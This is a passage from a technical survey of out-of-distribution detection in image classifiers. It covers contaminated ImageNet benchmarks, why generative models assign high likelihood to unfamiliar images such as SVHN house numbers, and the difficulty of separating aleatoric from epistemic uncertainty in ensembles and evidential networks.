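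Contamination on this scale can give a very good detector poor scores. Suppose a detector separates truly OOD images from ID images perfectly and treats the contaminated images in Species like any other ID images. It accepts as ID 95% of the 57% of Species images that are contaminated, so its FPR95 is about 54%, and its AUROC is 0.43 × 1 + 0.57 × 0.5, or roughly 0.72. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, for one strong detector, more than 85% of the supposed errors on Species were images that contained a known object.

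Removing the contaminated images lowered a vision transformer's false positive rate on Species by 25.6 points for the softmax score and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the rate fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The contamination had therefore raised the false positive rate of the Mahalanobis distance by about seven points more than that of the softmax score on each dataset, which is enough to affect a comparison between methods.

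The errors also penalise better networks. One photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, has oranges in the background, and oranges are an ImageNet class. The vision transformer recognised the oranges, so the benchmark recorded a failure to detect an out-of-distribution image. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the benchmark counted as a correct detection.

"In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation" introduces NINCO, a replacement dataset of 5,879 individually checked images in 64 classes. The paper recommends reporting results for each class, because an average hides large differences. Its best detector overall, a pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, often taking them for sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

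A network trained on the larger set of ImageNet-21K classes labelled 92% of the same seal photographs as fur seals, so the difference between fur seals and sea lions is visible in the images. But ImageNet's 1,000 classes include sea lions and no fur seals, so the members of an ensemble trained on them could all agree on "sea lion", much as the two cat–dog models agreed that the airplane was a cat. Near datasets like this lack the easy cues in SVHN, but they still penalise an ensemble for low epistemic uncertainty when that estimate is correct.

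Yang and colleagues object that datasets like NINCO, which draw on sources outside ImageNet, may introduce hidden covariate shifts. Their own dataset, ImageNet-OOD, avoids this but excludes all living things because WordNet's categories for organisms are inconsistent. It therefore can't test detection of a new dog breed or seal species, whereas more than half of NINCO's classes come from the Species dataset.

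Bitterwolf and colleagues also made simple artificial images that any detector should reject. With the Mahalanobis distance as the detection score, a pretrained ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, accepted every all-black, all-white and all-grey image, while the softmax score rejected all of them. A black frame from a broken camera is very far from an ordinary photograph, so good results on near classes do not guarantee good results on far ones.

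### Recent results and pretrained networks

The softmax score, a simple baseline, remains hard to beat on near datasets. *RankOOD* (2025) compares methods on near shift with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 as the ID data. The softmax score has an average AUROC of 0.839 and an FPR95 of 52.6%, and its AUROCs match those in the 2023 OpenOOD results. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for how unusual an image is compared with the training data as a whole, gets 0.842 and 49.5%. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, either detector would also accept about half of the near images.

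Out-of-distribution detection methods have improved more on far datasets than on near ones. In the OpenOOD results for ImageNet, ReAct raised the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.937 on far datasets but only from 0.760 to 0.774 on near ones. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that combining logits with features helped on textures for many networks but did not consistently help on ImageNet-OOD. In the 2026 probly benchmark, Hofman and colleagues found on iNaturalist and textures that deep ensembles beat a single network and that evidential models do badly. They therefore evaluated epistemic estimates on far data, where cues unrelated to a model's ignorance are most likely to help detection.

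The largest improvements in detection have come from changes to the networks themselves. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan argued in an influential 2021 paper that pretraining on large datasets improves detection, and later results mostly support this. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K detected NINCO's classes much better than networks trained on ImageNet alone. The type of pretraining also mattered, since several networks pretrained in other ways had some of the highest accuracies in the study but were surprisingly bad at detecting foreign images.

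Larger models have not closed the gap between near and far shift. The largest network that Li and colleagues tested was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, and its Max-Logit score had an FPR95 of 34% on textures and 45% on ImageNet-OOD.

Pretraining also makes it unclear which images are out of distribution. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that AUROC generally rose with accuracy, but networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a much higher AUROC at almost the same accuracy. ImageNet-OOD consists of ImageNet-21K images, so these networks had probably seen the supposedly new classes, and perhaps the same photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for a similar advantage on the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and found no substantial difference, so the effect may depend on how closely the test images match the pretraining data.

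A low uncertainty score on a class that appeared in pretraining may be correct, because the network has learned something about that class. For example, a network pretrained on images from across the internet has presumably seen house numbers like those in SVHN. If so, SVHN is not out-of-distribution for it in the sense the test requires, even if it was fine-tuned only on CIFAR-10.

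## Likelihoods of generative models on unfamiliar data

Most of the detectors discussed so far start from an image classifier. A generative model instead fits a probability density p(x) to the training images. This seems better suited to the benchmark, because the model directly estimates how common an image is in the training source. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed fitting such a model and rejecting any input whose density falls below a threshold. In 2018 several groups found that, on the standard pair of datasets, deep generative models assign higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images than to the familiar ones.

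### House numbers under a model of CIFAR-10

A normalizing flow is a generative model that can compute its density exactly. It is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a list of numbers of the same length, and training pushes these lists to look like Gaussian noise. The density is then

log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where the second term, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches the space around x. Researchers call the density that a model gives an input its likelihood.

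Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each of an image's 3,072 pixel values, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Held-out CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits per dimension and SVHN house numbers only 2.39, a difference of about 3,300 bits over a whole image. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, likewise gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, also gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihoods on the same pairs of datasets. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models changed almost nothing.

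Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, report an AUROC of 0.083 for detecting SVHN images by their low likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihoods separate the two datasets well, but SVHN images usually get the higher values, so flagging high likelihoods instead would give an AUROC of 0.917.

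When Nalisnick and colleagues reversed the pairing and trained Glow on SVHN, it assigned lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to SVHN images. The deep ensembles paper had tested its networks on this same pairing, with SVHN as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. A density model would have passed that test, and a researcher who ran no other would have had no reason to doubt the model.

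### Variance and complexity

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to the spread of pixel values. SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10, but its variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. The volume term accounted for SVHN's advantage in the ordinary Glow model, so they trained a version in which this term is the same for every image. SVHN still got the higher likelihood. They derived an approximate formula for this version, under which data with the same mean as the training data and a smaller variance get a higher likelihood whatever the network's parameters are.

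A much simpler model shows how strong this effect is in many dimensions. Suppose the 3,072 pixel values of the training images are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. The foreign images have the same mean and a variance of 0.8. Apart from a constant, the log density of each value x is −x²/2, so a foreign image scores higher by 0.1 per value on average, or 307 in total. The log density of training images has a standard deviation of only about 39, so nearly every foreign image gets a higher likelihood than nearly every training image. More training data would not help, because the model is already correct. If the datasets swap roles, the foreign images have the larger variance and get lower likelihoods, so they can be detected.

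Serrà and colleagues studied how image complexity affects likelihood. They gave twelve datasets to a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, and images of a single constant colour got the highest likelihoods while random noise got the lowest. They then simplified the noise by averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose at each step.

They measured an image's complexity by its size after lossless compression, for example as a PNG file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the likelihood was below −0.9. They conclude that compressed size would detect unfamiliar images about as well as the likelihood does. By the same reasoning, a detector that flags images with small PNG files should get an AUROC of around 0.9 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, although it uses no neural network and no CIFAR-10 training data.

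Their remedy subtracts an image's compressed size from the number of bits the generative model needs to encode it. Suppose a house number takes 2.4 bits per dimension under the model and 2.0 under the compressor, and a photograph takes 3.5 and 4.0. The scores are 0.4 and −0.5, so the house number now ranks as less familiar than the photograph. The table gives AUROCs for Glow, with CIFAR-10's training images as the in-distribution data.

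| Foreign images | Likelihood alone | With the complexity correction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 | 0.564 | 0.618 |

The last row is a control. Held-out CIFAR-10 images are not out-of-distribution, so their AUROC should be 0.5. Some of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 may therefore reflect the difference between images the model trained on and images it did not. With PixelCNN++, another generative model, the correction raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 only from 0.526 to 0.535.

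### Background pixels

Ren and colleagues, also in 2019, blamed the background, such as the empty area around a handwritten digit. Their method, as Serrà and colleagues describe it, trains a second model on randomly altered copies of the training images to capture the background, and scores each image by the ratio of the two models' likelihoods. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares this ratio with the complexity correction, using a variational autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST.

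| Foreign images | Likelihood alone | Background ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| SVHN | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| LSUN scenes | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Both remedies repair the failure on MNIST, but each reduces an almost perfect result elsewhere to about chance. The paper promotes a rival method, so its researchers had no incentive to tune these two. But Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, also found that remedies trained on altered images fail on certain foreign datasets. These failures are understandable because both remedies have the form of a density ratio, with the background model or the compressor standing in for the unknown foreign distribution. How well they work depends on how well the stand-in suits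 the test images.

### Pixels that neighbours can predict

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain why flows assign high likelihoods to simple images. Each layer hides part of the image and predicts it from the rest, and the likelihood is higher when the prediction is accurate. If the hidden pixels form a checkerboard, the layer can predict each one from its neighbours, which usually have a similar colour. This works on almost any picture, and a flow trained only on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits equally well. The smooth backgrounds of house numbers are easier to predict than fur or gravel, so they get higher likelihoods.

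Hiding half of the image did not stop this, because earlier layers learned to store information about one half in the other for later layers to use. Kirichenko and colleagues got better results by narrowing the networks inside the layers so that they could pass along less detail. The narrowed flows gave clothing a much higher likelihood than digits. On a harder pair, with flows trained on photographs of celebrities, SVHN images still received a slightly higher likelihood than the celebrity photographs.

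Kirichenko and colleagues also showed that flows can be trained to raise the likelihood of one dataset while lowering that of another. The architecture can therefore represent the difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but ordinary training does not require it to. They also prove a more general result. Because a finite set of training images has zero volume, one can move probability within any bounded density to make it arbitrarily high at any finite set of unfamiliar images, without changing its value at any training image. The original and altered densities fit the training set equally well, so only the network's inductive biases determine which one training finds.

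### Density depends on the coordinates

These explanations leave open whether a better model would solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect model might not, because the ranking of inputs by density depends on how the inputs are represented.

Suppose x is the brightness of a pixel, between 0 and 1, and its true density is 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so a detector that flags low densities would flag the dark pixel. If the same pixels are recorded as z = x⁴, the new density is the old one divided by the derivative 4x³, which gives 1/(2x²). This is 50 for the dark pixel and 0.62 for the bright one, so the detector would now flag the bright pixel, even though the pixels and their frequencies have not changed. Cameras apply brightness curves of this general kind before saving a photograph.

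Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change of coordinates can give the inputs almost any densities. In two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of an ordinary input and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The ratio of foreign to ID density avoids this problem because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. If foreign pixels are uniform in x, the ratio is 5 for the dark pixel and 0.56 for the bright one in either set of coordinates.

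Using density alone to detect out-of-distribution inputs amounts to assuming that those inputs are uniformly distributed. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the optimal detector under this assumption. But inputs that are uniform in x are not uniform in x⁴, so the assumption depends on a choice of coordinates, which researchers rarely defend.

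The argument is weaker for digital images than for continuous data. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each image has a probability rather than a density, and relabelling cannot change it. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction does not apply directly to such data, but argue that arbitrary choices about which inputs to treat as distinct have a similar effect. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues trained predicts discrete pixel values and also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to photographs, so the choice of coordinates cannot be the whole explanation.

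### High density and typical samples

A region can also have high density and still be so small that samples almost never fall in it. The standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions is densest at the origin, where its density is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that of a typical sample. Yet almost all samples lie about √3072, or 55, from the origin, because there is so much more volume at that distance.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that images behave similarly. An all-black image had the highest density of any input they gave their FashionMNIST model, but the model never generated one. Their CIFAR-10 model never generated anything like a house number either. They therefore propose flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. Their test averages −log p over a batch of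 images and compares the result with the average over the training set. They set the threshold by drawing many batches from held-out ID images and recording how far each batch's average is from the training average.

The test is much more sensitive when applied to batches. Suppose the likelihoods of individual ID images vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 bits per dimension. The averages of batches of 25 vary by only 0.12, so a shift of 0.5 in the mean becomes easy to detect. But Kirichenko and colleagues object that in most applications inputs do not arrive in batches that are entirely ID or entirely OOD.

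The test detected SVHN-like failures in several of the hard cases, although Nalisnick and colleagues report that results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models. The test cannot detect foreign data whose likelihoods resemble those of the training data. In the Gaussian example, the point with a first coordinate of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else passes because it lies at the typical distance from the mean, even though its first coordinate is 55 standard deviations away. The result also depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. Le Lan and Dinh show that every input passes in coordinates where the training distribution is uniform.

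### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute these failures to the models. According to Le Lan and Dinh, this argument assumes that the training and out-of-distribution distributions do not overlap. If no process that produces CIFAR-10 photographs could produce a house number, the true density of house-number images would be zero, and a perfect model would detect every one. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere.

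The reply does not seem to justify the likelihoods on SVHN. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and a house number differs from the nearest possible CIFAR-10 photograph by 30 levels at each of its 3,072 values. The noise then gives the house number a log density about 1.4 million lower than the photograph's. If the two kinds of image are really that far apart, a model that assigns house numbers a log-likelihood thousands of bits higher than photographs has made an estimation error. A perfect model might therefore pass on this pair of datasets, but it is not guaranteed to pass on others. In the example with variances of 1 and 0.8, it fails because the distributions overlap, even though it has no estimation error.

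### Flow and diffusion detectors since 2025

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have largely replaced flows as image generators. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that their exact likelihoods can also be computed, but have the same limits as older likelihoods. Many diffusion detectors therefore add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and flag the image if the result differs much from the original. This assumes that a model trained on ID images restores unfamiliar ones badly. Newer methods skip this reconstruction and use the noising process instead. *EigenScore* (2025) uses a covariance from the diffusion model, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) applies goodness-of-fit tests in a latent space.

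Järve and colleagues keep the likelihood but train a diffusion model on features from a pretrained ResNet-18 classifier instead of on pixels, to test whether the pixels cause the failure. Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier found that flows did much better on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The AUROCs were close to 1 when the training data were SVHN or celebrity photographs. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was only 0.73, far above the result on pixels but below what deep ensembles achieve on this pair.

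*FlowGuard* (2026) uses a flow-based model to detect attackers who try to copy an intrusion detection system by sending it synthetic queries. It warns that synthetic queries may get higher or lower likelihoods than legitimate ones, so the direction has to be calibrated for each dataset and model. The system uses legitimate validation queries to set an accepted range and flags queries whose likelihood falls below it. This is reasonable engineering, but a score whose direction has to be calibrated is hard to interpret as a measure of the model's ignorance.

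### Better models can be worse detectors

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives a one-dimensional example in which fit and detection conflict. The ID and OOD data come from normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 2, respectively. The model is also a normal distribution with variance 1, and only its mean can vary. The table gives the AUROC for three model means. The loss of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model to the true ID distribution.

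| Centre of the model | Loss of fit | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.5 | 0.92 |
| 0 (correct) | 0 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.08 |

The correct model assigns equally low densities to inputs far to the left and far to the right, although the OOD data lie on the right. When the model is centred at −3, its density falls steadily across almost all of the data, so it ranks inputs from left to right, as the density ratio does. Moving the centre further left brings the AUROC arbitrarily close to the best achievable value but makes the fit arbitrarily bad. A model centred at 3 fits the ID data exactly as badly as the one centred at −3 and ranks nearly all inputs in reverse order.

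Li and colleagues found a similar conflict on real data. They fitted one Gaussian per class to a ResNet-50's features for ImageNet, then worsened the fit by moving the covariances towards the identity matrix. Detection improved at every step. DDU's score is the same kind of density, so a higher AUROC for such a method does not necessarily mean it has learned the density better. RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on celebrity photographs did not consistently detect CIFAR-10 better when their ID likelihoods were higher. A diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, failed badly at detection when they used its training loss as the score.

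These results count against the third premise, that the separation comes only from epistemic uncertainty. In the example with variances of 1 and 0.8, the model has learned its training source perfectly and still fails the benchmark. A model centred at −3, where the training data almost never fall, gets 0.92. The PNG detector should do about as well on CIFAR-10 against SVHN without having learned anything. Swapping the datasets would reveal this problem, because with SVHN as the ID data the detector would flag house numbers and accept photographs. A paper that reports only one direction therefore leaves out an easy check.

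## Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty

Most uncertainty scores rise with aleatoric as well as epistemic uncertainty, so an ambiguous image from the training source can get the same score as an image from a different source. In the earlier cat–dog table, total entropy was 1 bit both for the animal the two models disagreed about and for the animal that neither could identify.

### Ambiguous digits

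In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, which introduced DDU, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) built a dataset called Dirty-MNIST to expose this problem. Half of its images are ordinary handwritten digits and half are ambiguous ones. They made each ambiguous image by blending two different digits inside a generative model, which could produce a shape between a 4 and a 9. They then gave each blended image several labels, sampled from the probabilities predicted by an ensemble of digit classifiers.

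They trained three networks on this mixture and tried to detect FashionMNIST's pictures of clothing. The table gives the AUROC for both the entropy of the softmax probabilities and DDU's density in feature space.

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Entropy did equally poorly on all three networks because many ambiguous digits had entropy as high as the clothing images. Feature density avoids this problem because the training set contains ambiguous digits, so their features are common. But it worked well only on the network designed to keep the features of different inputs apart, because on the other two the features of some clothing images overlapped those of digits.

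Entropy's weakness doesn't show on standard benchmarks because they contain few ambiguous images. Suppose every OOD image and every ambiguous ID image has an entropy of 1 bit, and all other ID images have almost zero entropy. The AUROC is 0.99 if 2% of the ID images are ambiguous, but 0.75 if half are. Mukhoti and colleagues note more generally that total uncertainty is a good measure of epistemic uncertainty when aleatoric uncertainty is known to be low, as in a carefully cleaned dataset.

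Their CIFAR-10 results show that isolating epistemic uncertainty does little to improve a score's performance on the benchmark. With an ensemble of five networks, total entropy got an AUROC of 0.977 against SVHN and mutual information got 0.972. Against CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.921 and 0.913. Mutual information did slightly better only on Tiny ImageNet, with 0.909 compared to 0.901 for total entropy.

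This may be why few researchers used an epistemic score. Mukhoti and colleagues listed ten papers on OOD detection, including those by Hendrycks and Gimpel and by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. Eight used only confidence or entropy, which measure total uncertainty, and two also tried mutual information. The list isn't exhaustive, but it covers some of the best-known methods.

Entropy is even less reliable when it comes from a single network. Suppose an ensemble gives two images the same total entropy, but the first has higher mutual information. Total entropy is the members' average entropy plus mutual information, so the average must be lower on the first image. At least one member therefore has lower entropy on that image, even though the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is higher there. A researcher who had trained only that network would rank the two images in the wrong order. In the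 experiments, networks trained on the same data gave the same out-of-distribution image low, high or intermediate entropy.

Mukhoti and colleagues also ran a test that needs no out-of-distribution images. In active learning, a model chooses which unlabelled images a person should label next, and a label for an ambiguous image teaches it little. They started with 20 labelled digits and added five at a time from a pool of 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The network reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels with DDU's density as the score, but peaked at about 50% with softmax entropy. An ensemble's mutual information also did much better than softmax entropy.

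When the pool held only clean digits, the gap was smaller. Reaching 90% accuracy took 155 labels with the ensemble's mutual information, 160 with DDU, 185 with the ensemble's total entropy and 245 with softmax entropy. A pool with sixty ambiguous images for every clean one is unlike most real datasets, so the 70% and 50% figures exaggerate what a user would gain. They still show a difference between the scores that does not appear when testing CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

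### Correlated estimates

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh looked for the same separation on photographs. They reimplemented nineteen uncertainty methods and ran all of them on CIFAR-10 and all but one on ImageNet. Twelve of these methods produce a distribution over predictions, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

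Mucsányi and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet, the correlation was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods and as high as 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. The correlation did not fall much when they artificially added epistemic uncertainty to the dataset. The two estimates therefore rank images in almost the same order, and the researchers conclude that the formula fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

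Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unavoidable on ImageNet, because it has fewer training examples in the regions where images are ambiguous, so a network's epistemic uncertainty is also higher there. One study estimated the size of this effect by comparing disagreement among human annotators with the models' epistemic estimates. It found a rank correlation of at most 0.45 and attributed the rest of the correlation between the models' aleatoric and epistemic estimates to the formulas used to compute them. But this calculation relies on the epistemic estimates whose validity is in doubt, and if they are noisy, 0.45 understates the unavoidable correlation.

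Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using a separate method for each kind of uncertainty. The Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary network had a rank correlation of only 0.15. That is encouraging, but a low correlation doesn't show that either score is right. In this benchmark, the Mahalanobis method was the only one tuned on the type of corrupted image used as OOD data, and it could not distinguish the network's correct predictions on ordinary ImageNet images from its errors. A good epistemic score should be able to do this to some extent, since some of the errors come from epistemic uncertainty.

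Paplhám and colleagues reply that a high correlation may be accurate. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and treated the annotators' votes as the true class probabilities. This let them compute the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true regret for each image, which had a correlation of 0.87. On smaller datasets with repeated labels, covering subjects such as plankton and tree species, the correlation was at most 0.62.

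An overconfident network can by itself produce this correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and regret. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 99% and "dog" 1% for two pictures. All the annotators call the first picture a cat, so its aleatoric part is zero and the regret is about 0.01 bits. For the second picture, 60% say cat and 40% say dog. The aleatoric part is 0.97 bits, and the regret is 1.7 bits because the network's 99% is far from the annotators' 60%. If a network is nearly certain about everything, its regret will be highest on the ambiguous images.

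The figures of 0.45 and 0.87 don't contradict each other, since they measure different things on different datasets. The first compares human disagreement with the models' own epistemic estimates, and the second compares it with the true regret. The 0.87 makes the correlations of 0.93 and above on CIFAR-10 look much less like a failure, but it is little evidence about ImageNet, where nobody in this exchange measured the true regret.

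Testing whether a method separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty requires images whose order clearly changes depending on which of the two true values ranks them. A method that separates them should get both rankings right. Paplhám and colleagues found two datasets, Pig and Treeversity#6, where total risk and regret clearly differ. They measured how far each method fell short of the best possible trade-offs between risk and regret, on a scale from 0 (optimal) to 1 (random). The best rule for abstaining ranks inputs by a weighted sum of true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so a method with good estimates of both should gain by combining them. In the median over methods, the best combination reduced the shortfall by only 4% on one dataset and 9% on the other, compared with the method's best single estimate. The remaining shortfalls were 0.40 and 0.28.

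So the current methods failed where the test could detect a failure. This supports Mucsányi and colleagues' conclusion, but not their use of correlation to reach it. The evidence comes from only two datasets, and the annotators' votes only approximate the true probabilities. Training on the votes instead of on one label per image should make such tests more informative. On the smaller datasets, it lowered the median correlation between total risk and regret from 0.95 to 0.76, which made the two tasks easier to tell apart.

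### Properties that mutual information lacks

The methods in these comparisons approximate a posterior, so approximation errors could explain some of the failures. But mutual information has problems even when the posterior is exact. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have, and show that mutual information lacks some of them.

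One property required of a measure of epistemic uncertainty is that total ignorance should get the highest value. Mutual information lacks this property. In the earlier coin example, the ignorant learner got only 0.28 bits. The maximum of 1 bit goes to a learner who knows more about the coin, being sure that it always lands the same way but not knowing which way.

The value should also depend on how widely the plausible probabilities are spread, not on where they lie. If two plausible models put the probability of "cat" at 40% and 60%, the mutual information is 0.03 bits. If they put it at 80% and 100%, the gap is the same but the mutual information is 0.11 bits.

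Someone who defines epistemic uncertainty as expected regret can accept both results. Log loss penalises an error of ten percentage points more heavily near certainty than near 50%, so expected regret is larger for the pair near certainty. Under squared loss, the epistemic term is the variance, which is 0.01 for both pairs. The objection is therefore stronger against interpreting mutual information as a measure of ignorance than against using it to predict regret under log loss.

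OOD detection benchmarks treat a foreign image as a case of ignorance. If an ensemble's members spread their predictions evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1 on a foreign image, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If half the members say 95% cat and the other half say 95% dog on a familiar image, it is 0.71 bits. A detector that scores images by mutual information would then rank the familiar image as more likely to be OOD.

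Wimmer and colleagues also question whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should add up to the total. Suppose a learner knows nothing about a coin that is in fact fair. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, and epistemic uncertainty should presumably also be at its maximum of 1 bit. That leaves 0 bits for aleatoric uncertainty, although its true value is 1 bit. They suggest that subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

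Their experiments with ensembles of ten networks showed the reverse problem. As they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 1% to 100% of the images, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell, although the noise in the images had not changed. Some of the epistemic uncertainty from limited training data had been included in the aleatoric estimate. When they shrank the images, to as small as 3 by 3 pixels, the epistemic estimate stayed very low even as accuracy collapsed.

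They also trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on random polygons. A deep ensemble and a Laplace approximation both gave the polygons higher total uncertainty. With the Laplace approximation, almost all of the increase was epistemic, while with the ensemble it was both epistemic and aleatoric. An AUROC for total uncertainty would not reveal this difference.

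Young gives an example in which new information increases mutual information. Suppose a label is the result of one fair coin flip, and the model's unknown parameter is the result of another. The label has 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it aleatoric, because knowing the parameter would not help to predict it. The learner then finds out whether the two flips match. Knowing the parameter would now reveal the label, so the whole bit becomes epistemic, even though the learner is as uncertain about the label as before.

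### Evidential networks

Evidential models use a single network instead of training several. For each image, the network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. A wide distribution is supposed to mean high epistemic uncertainty. But the training labels don't indicate how wide the distribution should be.

According to Young, *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that minimising a loss does not give a network an incentive to represent this second-order uncertainty faithfully. For example, if the loss is the log loss averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, the network minimises it by putting all the weight on a single set of class probabilities. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty would then be zero for every training image.

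Designers can add a penalty that keeps the distribution wide, but then the penalty determines the width. Suppose 90% of the training images of some kind are cats and 10% are dogs. The loss is the averaged log loss plus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Dirichlet distribution to a uniform one. The loss is lowest when the two Dirichlet parameters are

1 + 0.9/λ and 1 + 0.1/λ.

With λ = 0.1, the parameters of the target Beta distribution are 10 and 2, which match the posterior from a uniform prior after seeing nine cats and one dog. With λ = 0.01 they are 91 and 11, which match the posterior after a hundred images. The standard deviation of the probability of "cat" is about 0.10 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. More training images bring the network closer to the target distribution but do not make that distribution narrower, because its parameters do not depend on the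 number of images.

The width can still be useful for comparing images. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) describe the epistemic measures from evidential models as relative, not absolute, and report problems with identifiability and convergence in training. An evidential network could therefore in principle get a high AUROC with a score that does not measure how much it has learned, although these models did badly in the probly benchmark.

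### Fading disagreement in large networks

Disagreement within an ensemble, measured by mutual information, should shrink as the training set grows. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, mutual information falls in proportion to 1/n for n training examples. For a coin, the formula gives about 0.007 bits after 100 tosses and 0.0007 bits after 1,000. These assumptions are doubtful for networks with more weights than training images, but most people would still expect disagreement to fall with more data.

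Disagreement can also fade when the training set stays the same. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10, averaged their predictions within groups, and measured the mutual information between the groups. As the groups got larger, their averages became more alike, and the mutual information on SVHN collapsed.

In the cat–dog example, one model predicts 90% cat and the other 90% dog, which gives a mutual information of 0.53 bits. Suppose an ensemble contains many models of each type, and a researcher groups them in pairs, one of each, and averages the predictions within each pair. Every pair then predicts 50% for each class, so the pairs agree and the mutual information is zero. The total entropy is still 1 bit because the overall average has not changed. The formula now counts all of it as aleatoric, even though the data and the networks are the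 same.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may do this kind of averaging internally, since each layer combines the outputs of many units. In his experiments on handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks got wider, while their accuracy stayed about the same. He recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large networks, including vision transformers, into smaller parts. He accepts that the pattern could have other explanations. He also cites a 2024 preprint in which Fellaji and Pennerath found the same collapse in simple networks.

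The effect on the benchmark was small and went in both directions. With the grouped CIFAR-10 networks, the AUROC against SVHN slowly fell as the groups grew. With the wider digit networks, the AUROC against clothing rose slightly, even though the average gap between digit and clothing scores shrank. A researcher who reported only the AUROC would have concluded that the wider networks gave better epistemic uncertainty estimates, but a user with a fixed threshold on mutual information would have caught fewer clothing images.

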